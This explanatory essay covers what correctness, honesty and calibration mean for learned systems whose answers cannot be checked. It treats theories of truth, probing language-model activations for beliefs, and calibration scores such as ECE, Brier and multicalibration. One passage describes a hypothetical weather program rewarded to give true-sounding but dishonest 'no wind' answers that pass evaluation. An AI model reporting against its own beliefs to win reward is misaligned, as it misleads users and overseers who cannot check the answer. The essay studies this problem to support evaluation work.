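# What correctness and calibration mean for learned systems whose answers cannot be checked directly

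## What goes wrong when an answer cannot be checked?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include language models, which produce text in reply to text, and diagnostic classifiers that take an X-ray and return the name of a disease. Whatever the system returns is its output. Many outputs are answers to questions, and some include a stated confidence, which is a number, such as 80%, that estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

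People usually measure how good such a system is by running it on questions whose answers they already know. If 164 of 200 outputs match the answer key, the system's accuracy is 82%. If the system also states its confidence in each answer, they can check whether about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence match the key. This fit between confidence and frequency of success is called calibration.

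Machine-learning researchers call the contents of the answer key "ground truth". *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes it as the field's working notion of truth, on which a system is more truthful the closer its outputs come to the ground truth. But ground truth can be wrong, because people chose the questions, settled the categories and wrote the labels, and they may have done it badly. Munn and colleagues cite research on medical systems that failed unexpectedly in real clinics because the ground truth covered what doctors knew but not how they worked. They also imagine a model trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. If the answer key came from the same texts, that answer would be marked correct. A more cautious term is "reference standard", meaning the label, measurement or procedure that an evaluation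 treats as the right answer, whether or not it is right.

Often no answer key exists. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, it had 40 English-speaking workers look at several sample responses to a request and mark the best one. OpenAI then used their preferences in place of an answer key, although Munn and colleagues point out that the workers disagreed with one another significantly.

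A question is uncheckable when the people concerned cannot now compare its answer with the truth by direct inspection. Which questions are uncheckable therefore depends on the time and on the people. Early in 2023, Munn and colleagues wrote that a language model had no procedure for verifying what it produced. The blog post *LLM’s Verification Problem* (April 2026) describes systems that produce an answer, check it and try again until the result is satisfactory. Such loops work where checking an answer takes less effort than finding one. A computer can run a piece of code, a proof assistant such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof, and a reader can click on a web address to see whether it exists.

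### Five kinds of uncheckable question

Outside that comfortable region, questions resist checking for different reasons.

Some answers cannot be checked yet because the outcome is not known. Suppose a system predicts in 2026 that Japan will have fewer than 100 million inhabitants in 2060. Nobody can check this today, but doing so only requires waiting for a census.

Checking the answers may take too much work. *LLM's Verification Problem* describes a system that must fetch one number from a table in each of a million PDF files, where the table is sometimes a blurred image. To check an answer, a person has to repeat the whole task by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number. The task is simple, but nobody will do it a million times. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had a similar problem in late 2022 and banned answers written by ChatGPT.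 According to Munn and colleagues, its staff complained that the answers were often wrong, typically looked good and were very easy to produce.

People may lack the skill to check an answer. For example, a chess program trained on millions of games might rate a crowded position as a forced win for White. The rules of chess determine whether this is correct, but no grandmaster can follow the variations far enough to confirm it, however much time or money is available.

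An answer may be impossible to check because there is no agreed method for checking it. For example, biologists can cheaply and reliably measure a lobster's reflexes, its nerve activity and what it learns to avoid. But they do not agree on which of these measurements, if any, would show whether a lobster feels pain when it goes into boiling water.

A question may also have no factual answer. *LLM's Verification Problem* gives the example of whether a certain poem is beautiful, and sets such questions aside to keep the subject tractable. That is reasonable for an engineer, but anyone who asks what "correct" means has to consider them, because people ask learned systems about taste and value all the time and get replies in the same assured tone as for any other question.

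What an evaluator can do varies across these cases. For the PDF files, a random sample can estimate the error rate. If a clerk checks 400 of the million answers and finds 12 wrong, the rate is about 3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points with 95% confidence, though the clerk still doesn't know which unchecked answers are wrong. Sampling doesn't help with the chess position if the checkers can't judge any position that difficult. More measurement of lobsters may only give the parties more to disagree about. A common remedy is to have a second language model check the first. *LLM’s Verification Problem* calls this circular where checking is as hard as solving, which seems a little too strong, because a second model can still give the clerk useful information, but only if it goes wrong on different files from the first.

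These categories are rough. The lobster question might have no answer, in which case it belongs with the poem. Some questions about the past don't fit well in any category, because the evidence is gone and no amount of money can recover it. The closest category is checks that cost too much.

### The sealed jar

Take an opaque jar of coins, sealed, whose contents nobody has ever counted. A system receives the jar's weight and dimensions and answers that it holds 312 coins, with 60% confidence. If the jar holds 312 coins the answer is right, and if it holds any other number the answer is wrong. It is one or the other already, although nobody has looked. (The 60% is harder to call right or wrong, since neither 312 coins nor 305 would by itself show that 60% was a mistaken figure.)

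That defines what makes an answer about the jar correct. A test, by contrast, is a procedure that gives evidence that an answer is correct, such as weighing the jar. Suppose the full jar weighs 2,340 grams, an empty jar of the same make weighs 780 grams and one coin weighs 5 grams. The jar should then hold (2,340 − 780) / 5 = 312 coins. This is good evidence, but it can mislead. If a 35-gram pebble lies among the coins, the same calculation gives 312 for a jar that holds 305.

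Suppose someone defines "correct" as "agrees with the weighing". The pebble then no longer counts as a source of error, because 312 is correct by definition, even though anyone who broke the seal would still count 305. A count would quickly expose this mistake if people opened the jar, but it can last indefinitely if nobody ever does. The particular danger with uncheckable questions is that people come to treat the best available test as the definition of correctness, because they have no competing test.

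In a 1912 chapter, *Truth and Falsehood* (available from Standard Ebooks), Bertrand Russell separated the question of what we mean by truth from the question of how we can know which beliefs are true. Confusing them, he wrote, produces an answer that fits neither. His example is the belief that Charles I died on the scaffold, which is true because of an event in the seventeenth century. Nobody could discover its truth by examining the belief alone, and the belief that he died in his bed would be false however vivid or careful it was. Likewise, fluency, high confidence and tidy reasoning may all be evidence that a system's output is correct, but none of them makes it correct. Russell allowed one exception, for beliefs about future things within the believer's own power, such as catching a train. A learned system's forecast can also help to make itself correct, as when enough depositors read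 a forecast of a bank run and act on it.

The American idealist Brand Blanshard rejected this separation in 1939. He argued that if truth consisted in correspondence to objective facts, coherence among beliefs could not be the test of truth, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match the facts. Since coherence is the test, he concluded, truth cannot be correspondence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) sets out this argument and Nicholas Rescher's reply, which looks decisive. Rescher replies that the argument needs coherence to be an infallible test, while all anybody has reason to claim is that it is a good but fallible one. Weighing the jar is also a good but fallible test. A practical difficulty remains, because to learn that weighing is a good test, somebody must at some point have opened some jars or had other reasons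 to trust the scales.

### What three accounts of truth imply

The definition was easy to give for the jar because coins are a simple case. A general definition has to draw on theories of truth, which matter here only for what each implies about an answer that nobody can verify.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes correspondence accounts as holding that truth consists in a relation to reality. In Russell's version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none, whether or not anyone can check. Adler (2022), in *Tests of Truth in Philosophy*, stresses that correspondence is itself no test of truth. The encyclopedia's entry on coherence gives the example of the claim that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807. Presumably nobody will ever know whether she did, but on a correspondence account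 "ten" is still right or wrong, and if it is wrong, some other number is right. The same entry answers the objection that nobody can step outside their own beliefs to compare them with the facts. It replies that being unable to know whether a claim corresponds to reality does not imply that the claim fails to correspond. The poem is a harder case for correspondence accounts. If there is no fact about its beauty, "it is beautiful" is false, but correspondence theorists differ on whether the mere lack of a fact can make "it is not beautiful" true.

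Deflationary accounts deny that truth has any underlying nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), everything significant about truth lies in a schema: "*p*" is true if, and only if, *p*. "The jar holds 312 coins" is true if, and only if, the jar holds 312 coins. This schema also makes no mention of verification, so an answer that cannot be checked can still be true. Deflationists deny that there is a common explanation of why true answers are true. The political history of Venezuela explains why Caracas is its capital, the physics of the solar system explains why the Earth goes round the Sun, and on this view the two truths share no further explanation. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people generalise. "Every answer the system gave about the PDF files is true" replaces a million separate claims, one for each table,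 which nobody could write out. For the poem, the schema yields only that "the poem is beautiful" is true if the poem is beautiful, so the reader still has to decide whether it is.

Epistemic accounts define truth by what inquirers could justify, know or agree on, so whether an answer can be verified bears on whether it is correct. The strictest is verificationism, which holds that a claim is correct if and only if somebody could in principle verify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of uranium in a region of the universe too distant for us to inspect within the universe's expected lifespan. A verificationist has no reason to hold that "there is uranium there" is either true or false, and so must give up bivalence, the principle that every claim is one or the other. Less strict versions define truth as what would be justified under ideal conditions,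 or as the end of inquiry. All of these accounts depend heavily on what "in principle" means. A person could open any one of the million files or break the seal on the jar, so those answers are still right or wrong. For the chess position, it depends on whose powers of calculation count. If no method could settle the lobster question even in principle, then on an epistemic account it has no correct answer.

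For most questions of practical interest, then, the three accounts agree. An answer that goes unchecked only because checking takes too much work or money is already correct or incorrect, and a prediction will be one or the other when its date arrives. The accounts differ on questions whose evidence is lost, questions that no method can settle, and questions of taste. Some philosophers combine them. Michael Lynch, a pluralist about truth, suggests that claims about material objects may be true by corresponding to something, and moral claims by a kind of warranted assertibility, roughly having good enough grounds. On this view, a learned system that answers both kinds of question in one conversation would be correct in two different ways.

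### Four candidate accounts

None of these theories gives evaluators a way to score an answer, so people who have to judge uncheckable answers tend to use more readily available standards. Four are common, and each can serve as a definition or as a test. The first is calibration, by which a system does well if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The second is agreement with a reference standard, by which an answer is correct if it matches the label, measurement or procedure that the evaluation has adopted. The third is agreement among experts, by which an answer is correct if it matches the judgement of competent people. The fourth is idealised convergence, by which the correct answer is the one that inquirers would reach with unlimited evidence, time and care.

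People also often support an answer by pointing out that the system's answers are consistent with one another, or that the system has done well on questions people could check. They offer these points as evidence for the answer, not as a definition of what makes it correct.

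## Is the system's answer being judged, or its belief?

Before applying any of these standards, an evaluator has to decide what to apply them to. Suppose a system answers that the sealed jar holds 312 coins, with 60% confidence. The evaluator could judge the answer, the stated confidence, or the system's internal belief, if it has one. A language model computes long lists of numbers on its way to an answer, and some pattern in those numbers might work like a belief about the jar. That pattern might correspond to 305 coins even though the model writes "312" because the person asking had mentioned that number.

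### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system honest when it accurately reports its beliefs, and shows that truthfulness and honesty can differ. Its running example is a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. At some point the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the program has learned of the jam, it should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how often the wind blows there.

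Two variations on this example show how an answer's honesty can differ from its truth. In the first, a gale is blowing, but the gauge shows no wind and the program has no information about the jam. Its internal state agrees with the gauge, so when it answers "there is no wind", the answer is honest but false. In the second, the gauge jams at 50 km/h on a still day, and a ferry company has trained the program with rewards for answers that keep the boats running. The program's internal state corresponds to a strong wind, but it answers "there is no wind". This answer is true but dishonest, and an evaluator who checked only the sentence would mark it correct.

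A ferry passenger cares about the wind and has little reason to care about the program's internal state, but honesty matters more when nobody can check the answer. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but cannot make out an object's shape from a cloud of points, which the drone may be able to do. If the drone reports honestly, the operator learns whatever it has worked out, but the report will be false whenever the drone's belief is false.

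Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that gives whatever answers people would accept as true can earn the same marks as an honest one. This is one reason to look for beliefs inside the system.

### Reading a belief from the activations

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot receive the dollar, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can see and change every number inside a model, and they have no comparable access to a human brain.

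The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes only a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. To train a probe, researchers feed the model many statements labelled true or false, record the activations for each, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

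A real model has thousands of activations at each step, but two are enough to show how a probe works. Suppose "Paris is the capital of France" produces the activations (3, 1) and "Penguins can fly" produces (1, 2). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for Paris and −1 for the penguins. If positive scores mean "true", the probe classifies both correctly.

Probes work well for some purposes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes applied to its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

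The early results for truth were less solid than they looked. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein had tested these probes in earlier work by adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes given some training on other negated sentences. Random guessing would score about 50%. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original data, perhaps whether the words in a sentence usually occur together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do with or without "not".

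That failure was specific to one set of probes and does not show that models lack a representation of truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later classifier, by Bürger and colleagues, that used the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. With some extra processing, it separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy. However, the test statements were unambiguous, and people need a probe least for statements like these.

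### Four conditions for a belief-like state

High accuracy on labelled statements is not enough to show that a probe has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting as a belief, which a pattern of activations can meet to varying degrees.

To meet the accuracy condition, the probe's readings must be mostly true on matters where the system ought to have true beliefs. If the probe yields degrees of confidence, researchers should grade them with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability it actually holds. The argument for this condition is that true beliefs should help explain why the system performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare applying it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room and leaves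 monetary policy for later. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after training on most of the internet.

Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together. A probe that gives high confidence to "Paris is in France" should give low confidence to "Paris is not in France", and it should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" as on "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". A tester can check whether the probabilities that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars and an odd number of stars add up to 1, as they should, even though nobody knows which is true.

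A state is uniform if the same method of reading it works across subjects. A tester can check this by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on plants or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from a 2023 experiment by Marks and Tegmark, in which the pattern that separated true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also admit that this condition is partly about convenience, since a model could track the truth with a different pattern for each subject, which would make its beliefs hard for researchers to read.

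The condition of use requires that the model use the state in a way appropriate to a belief when it produces its output. Researchers test this by changing the activations. In the two-number example, they could replace (3, 1) with (1, 3), which lowers the probe's score from 2 to −2, and then see whether the model still affirms that Paris is the capital of France. If it does, the probe may have found something that the model computes but does not use. A change in the answer is harder to interpret, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them, and researchers do not know in detail how a model combines its beliefs with the other influences on its output.

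Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on the attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy. When they pushed the activations in the direction that a probe had found, the models' behaviour changed reliably, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. For uniformity, training the probes on diverse data produced a direction for truth that stayed consistent across subjects. Results for the attention heads were particularly encouraging.

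This is considerably better evidence than the 2023 probes gave. But the result on coherence was moderate, which is disappointing for uncheckable questions because coherence is the condition researchers can test most easily without knowing the answers. The uniformity result also depended on varied training data, in which every statement needs a label.

### Beliefs about matters nobody can check

Researchers can check the accuracy condition only on claims whose truth or falsity they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a good test set cannot include "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity" or "most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins", although people would like to know what a model believes about such claims. So if a model has a belief about multivitamins, researchers must identify it in some other way.

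A tester can still check coherence by comparing the probe's output for the multivitamin claim with its output for the negation. The tester can also carry out part of the test for use by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's answer about multivitamins changes. Uniformity helps less than it seems to, because showing that a probe works on a new subject requires labeled statements about that subject, and nobody can label the ones about multivitamins. The researcher can only extrapolate that a probe that worked for cities, plants, numbers and chemistry probably works for multivitamins too. This argument gets stronger as the known subjects become more varied.

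The extrapolation is risky because other properties would coincide with truth on any usable test set. Herrmann and Levinstein list several, such as being accepted by the scientific community, or being both true and easy to verify online. Testers can label only settled claims, and these are mostly claims that scientists accept. Suppose a probe has found a representation of what scientists accept. The probe would be accurate on the test set and fairly coherent, since people who accept a claim usually reject its negation. It could work across every scientific subject, and the model might well use the representation to write answers. The probe could therefore meet all four conditions, yet its output in the multivitamin example would reflect scientific opinion rather than truth.

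Researchers could narrow the possible explanations by testing the probe on facts that they know but that no published text contains, such as the remainder when a newly chosen twelve-digit number is divided by 97, or the result of an experiment that finished this morning. If the probe succeeded, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that it detects published opinion, at least on matters the model can compute or infer. It would be weaker evidence about multivitamins, where the model may have only published opinion to rely on.

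### Whether language models have beliefs at all

All of this assumes that the system might have a belief. Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, warns that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although such systems are "fundamentally not like us". In an earlier version, he argued that a bare model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, and would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. A more radical paper, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argues that models lack the intentions needed for their words to mean anything. If so, the model's sentence about the jar is neither true nor false. The same paper grants, however, that people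 can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs. Someone could treat "312" like a reading on a set of scales and ask whether it is the right number.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer the argument from prediction by distinguishing a system's goal from its means of reaching it. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left descendants, and people still track the truth in some areas because doing so helped with that. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that perhaps no model meets their conditions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that we can attribute beliefs to a model without treating them as equivalent to human ones, just as people say that a dog believes something without supposing that it believes exactly as they do. Goldstein and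 Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but inconclusive evidence on whether they also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

An evaluator can judge a system's answers without settling whether it has genuine beliefs. On a view called interpretivism, a system has a belief if the hypothesis that it is rational and holds that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. Many people would say that real belief takes more, so Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is whatever meets the interpretivist's definition, and that Chalmers is defining a new term, not making a claim about what belief really is. A quasi-belief is enough for judging answers, because to call an answer dishonest,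 an evaluator needs a state that has content, guides the system's behaviour in many settings and conflicts with the sentence produced. Whether the state is a genuine belief matters more for other questions, such as whether anyone can harm the system.

As Wilder observes, any behaviour will fit some bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing quasi-beliefs to a system is useful only if the attribution assumes a fairly rational agent and the resulting predictions come true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. They took 500 cases of each kind and gave each model 16 questions about every case, three on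 how likely the event was and thirteen that required a decision.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α and β (which must be positive) are fixed for each question. A higher *z* can therefore only make "yes" more likely. They inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weak models did much worse.

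The experiment also connects belief with stated confidence. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other responses gave together. A bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so a model that states 30% and declines the bet is not acting on its stated figure. Weaker models were often inconsistent in this way, and many were more reluctant when the same choice was presented as a bet than as a probability threshold. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest model. However, a model that reports probabilities well may still report its reasons poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between pairs of options and said which attribute had mattered most, but their statements only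 partly matched what drove the choices.

Smolin and Wilder did not need to know whether any patient had kidney disease to infer *z*, so their method can identify a quasi-belief about an uncheckable matter, where the accuracy condition cannot be applied. This does not rule out the rival explanations, because a model that gave a typical doctor's answer to every question could also produce a single consistent *z*. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

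They also found that a quasi-belief can belong to a conversation as much as to a model. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. An evaluator who compares an answer from one conversation with a belief measured in another may therefore mistake a difference in reasoning for dishonesty.

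## What does calibration require, and what does it leave open?

An honest report of confidence can still mislead. Suppose a system states 90% exactly when its internal state corresponds to 90%, but only half of those answers are right. The system is not dishonest, yet its figures are far too high. The standard it fails is calibration, which requires that, for every confidence *p* that the system states,

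P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the system attached confidence *p* to it.

Weather forecasters have long worked to this standard, and Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), cites evidence that experienced forecasters meet it on the whole. Their conditions are ideal, since they make a forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained. Van Fraassen points out in *Calibration* (1983) that a meteorologist who announces an 80% chance of rain need not be ashamed if the day stays dry. Whether 80% was a good figure depends on how often it rains on all the days given that forecast. Calibration likewise applies to the 60% confidence about the sealed jar only as one of many judgments made at 60%.

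### Scoring a set of forecasts

A test rarely contains enough answers at each exact level of confidence, so evaluators group similar levels together. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this. They sort a person's forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, work out how often the event happened in each bin, and plot the results. If the person is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Machine-learning researchers often reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error or ECE:

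ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share correct in bin *b*|,

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin *b*. Suppose a system gives 120 answers with 90% confidence, of which 96 (80%) are right, and 80 answers with 60% confidence, of which 52 (65%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Binning can hide calibration errors. A bin might contain 50 answers given at 82% confidence, 45 of them right, and 50 given at 88%, only 40 of them right. The average confidence and the share correct are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the system did worse where it was more confident.

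The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. It is also strictly proper. If a forecaster believes a claim with probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time expects a score of 0.1875.

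Grouping the answers by stated confidence splits the Brier score into two parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(*p*_k − *y*_k)² + Σ (n_k / n) *y*_k(1 − *y*_k),

where *p*_k is a stated level of confidence and *y*_k is the share correct at that level. The sum with the squares measures miscalibration. The other sum measures refinement, and it is small when the forecaster has sorted the statements into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false.

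Three people estimate the probability that each of 100 statements is true, and 50 of the statements are true. Ann gives every statement 50%. Ben gives 90% to 50 statements, 45 of which are true, and 10% to the rest, 5 of which are true. Carla also gives 90% to 50 statements and 10% to the rest, but all of her 90% statements are true and all of her 10% statements are false.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
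|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Carla | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts have no discrimination, meaning they don't help anyone tell the true statements from the false ones. Carla is miscalibrated, since she should have said 100% and 0%, but her forecasts are still more useful than Ben's.

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, argues that calibration matters because it lets people predict how their decisions will turn out overall. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3, so carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Suppose the 100 statements are "it will rain today" on 100 different days. Someone who follows Ann carries the umbrella every day and has 50 units of annoyance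 from the 50 dry days. Someone who follows Ben has 20 units, 5 from carrying it on 5 dry days and 15 from getting wet on 5 others. In both cases the listener could have calculated the total in advance from the forecasts alone. Carla's forecasts also imply a total of 20, but her listener's actual total is 0.

### Calibrated on which questions?

Höltgen defines calibration for a set of predictions, so changing the set can change whether the predictor is calibrated. If Ann gets 100 new statements, 80 of them true, and does exactly what she did before, she becomes badly miscalibrated. A claim that a system is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

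Pooling questions can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. Suppose a system states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers about history, of which 90 are right, and in each of 100 answers about medicine, of which 50 are right. Together, 140 of the 200 answers are right, which is exactly 70%, but a patient who relied on that figure would trust the medical answers too much.

In an example from van Fraassen, a forecaster gives 30% to "rain", 50% to "rain or snow" and 30% to "rain, snow or hail" on each of 100 days. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and there is snow or hail on 60 days. Of the 200 forecasts at 30%, 60 come true, and of the 100 at 50%, 50 come true, so calibration is perfect. Yet the forecaster has called "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow", even though the first happens whenever the second does. A coherence test would detect this error without any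 weather records.

The standard remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a system to be calibrated within every group on a fixed list, where the groups may overlap. The system that was overconfident about medicine would fail this requirement if medicine were on the list. To measure the failure, evaluators sort each group's answers into bins by confidence. For each bin, they multiply the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers by the fraction of all questions that fall in that group and bin. They then report the largest result across all groups and bins.

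Multicalibration error is unreliable when estimated from small samples. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this using artificial worlds in which the true probabilities are known. In one world, a short memo describes a paper submitted for peer review, and the world's rules imply that a paper with this description has an 86.0% chance of acceptance. On real data nobody has that figure, because each paper is either accepted or not, and the outcome doesn't reveal how likely it was. *ProbabilityBench* reports that in two of its three worlds, even a forecaster who stated the true probabilities would receive a positive multicalibration error when that error is estimated from sampled outcomes.

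Someone must also choose which groups to list. If the list contains subjects but not languages, a system can be calibrated in every subject while being overconfident in Spanish and underconfident in English. A longer list helps, but only up to a point. If every possible set of questions counts as a group, each question is a group by itself, and a system is calibrated on all of them only if it gives 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every incorrect one. Höltgen reaches the same limit by considering decisions, because forecasts would have to be perfect to predict the result of every possible policy correctly.

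The need for labels is a more serious limit when questions cannot be checked. Suppose a system states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, people can check 900 of them, and 720 of those are right. The system is calibrated on the 900, but the remaining 100 may contain 80 correct answers or none. "Questions nobody can check" is an obvious group to put on the list, but nobody can calculate the calibration gap for it.

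### The forecaster's own view

Perhaps a rational forecaster needs no outside check. A theorem that Dawid proved in 1982 seems at first to support this. He considered a forecaster who is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the probability axioms, and who each day forecasts the next day's weather after learning how all her earlier forecasts turned out. Such a forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The result covers any endless selection of days, such as Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30%, as long as the rule for choosing a day doesn't depend on that day's outcome. (Otherwise a critic could select only the dry days.)

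In the simplest case, the forecaster names a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a figure she thinks equally likely to be too high or too low. She has already used what she learned from earlier days to choose that figure, so by her own probabilities each day is like a new toss of a fair coin. She must therefore expect about half the temperatures to exceed her medians, and must put the chance that 80 or more out of 100 do so at less than one in a billion. The general proof similarly relies on each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, having an expected value of zero by her own probabilities, given everything that came before. The errors therefore tend to cancel, and she is certain that their average will shrink to zero.

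Dawid thought this result damaged the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know it, but the theorem obliges a coherent forecaster to give that possibility probability zero. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might really happen. (He made an exception for events such as a dart landing on one exactly specified point.)

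A coherent forecaster also cannot correct herself by adjusting her forecasts to match her record. If it rained on only 20% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain, she might decide to say 20% whenever she is inclined to say 30%. But she already knew her record when she arrived at 30%, so she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent.

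Dawid noticed that none of this is a problem for a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users never thought it infallible, so they can modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities in the same tentative way, even if that means giving up coherence. This is sound advice for anyone using a learned system, but it assumes that they can see the predictions fail.

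Joseph Kadane was less troubled, and replied in a comment printed with Dawid's paper that coherence is a very mild constraint. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. By the theorem, that person is also certain of being calibrated, but one dry odd-numbered day would prove them wrong. Kadane's example shows that a forecaster's certainty of its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated, which seems to settle the matter for present purposes.

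Dawid had left open whether some coherent set of probabilities might be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes ruled this out in 1985 in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any coherent forecaster, we can imagine weather that depends on her forecasts. When she gives a chance of rain of 50% or less, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher, and when she gives a chance *x* above 50%, the true chance is 1 − *x*. Rain then follows forecasts of 30% about 80% of the time and forecasts of 90% about 10% of the time, and no forecast she could make would match the frequency of rain that follows it. Forecasts don't affect actual weather, but they might affect what bank depositors do.

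In *The calibration question* (1984), Lad argued that the long-run frequency of success is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. He proposed treating calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and under his definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. A forecaster with a bad record may attribute some of it to luck, but must weigh that explanation against her sense that she knew too little.

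Lad is right that, for a single event like the jar, the success rate of a system's other answers doesn't show that 60% was the right confidence. But his definition can't help anyone choose between forecasters if the person who expects rain on every odd-numbered day also satisfies it. Luck is also a poor explanation for something that had less than one chance in a billion.

### Calibration without knowledge

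In Oakes's example, the forecaster fails because the weather can depend on the exact probability she announces. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let her choose that probability partly at random. They treated forecasting as a game in which an opponent, Nature, picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. Every method without randomisation does badly on some sequence, but with randomisation she can bring her stated probabilities and the actual frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever the sequence.

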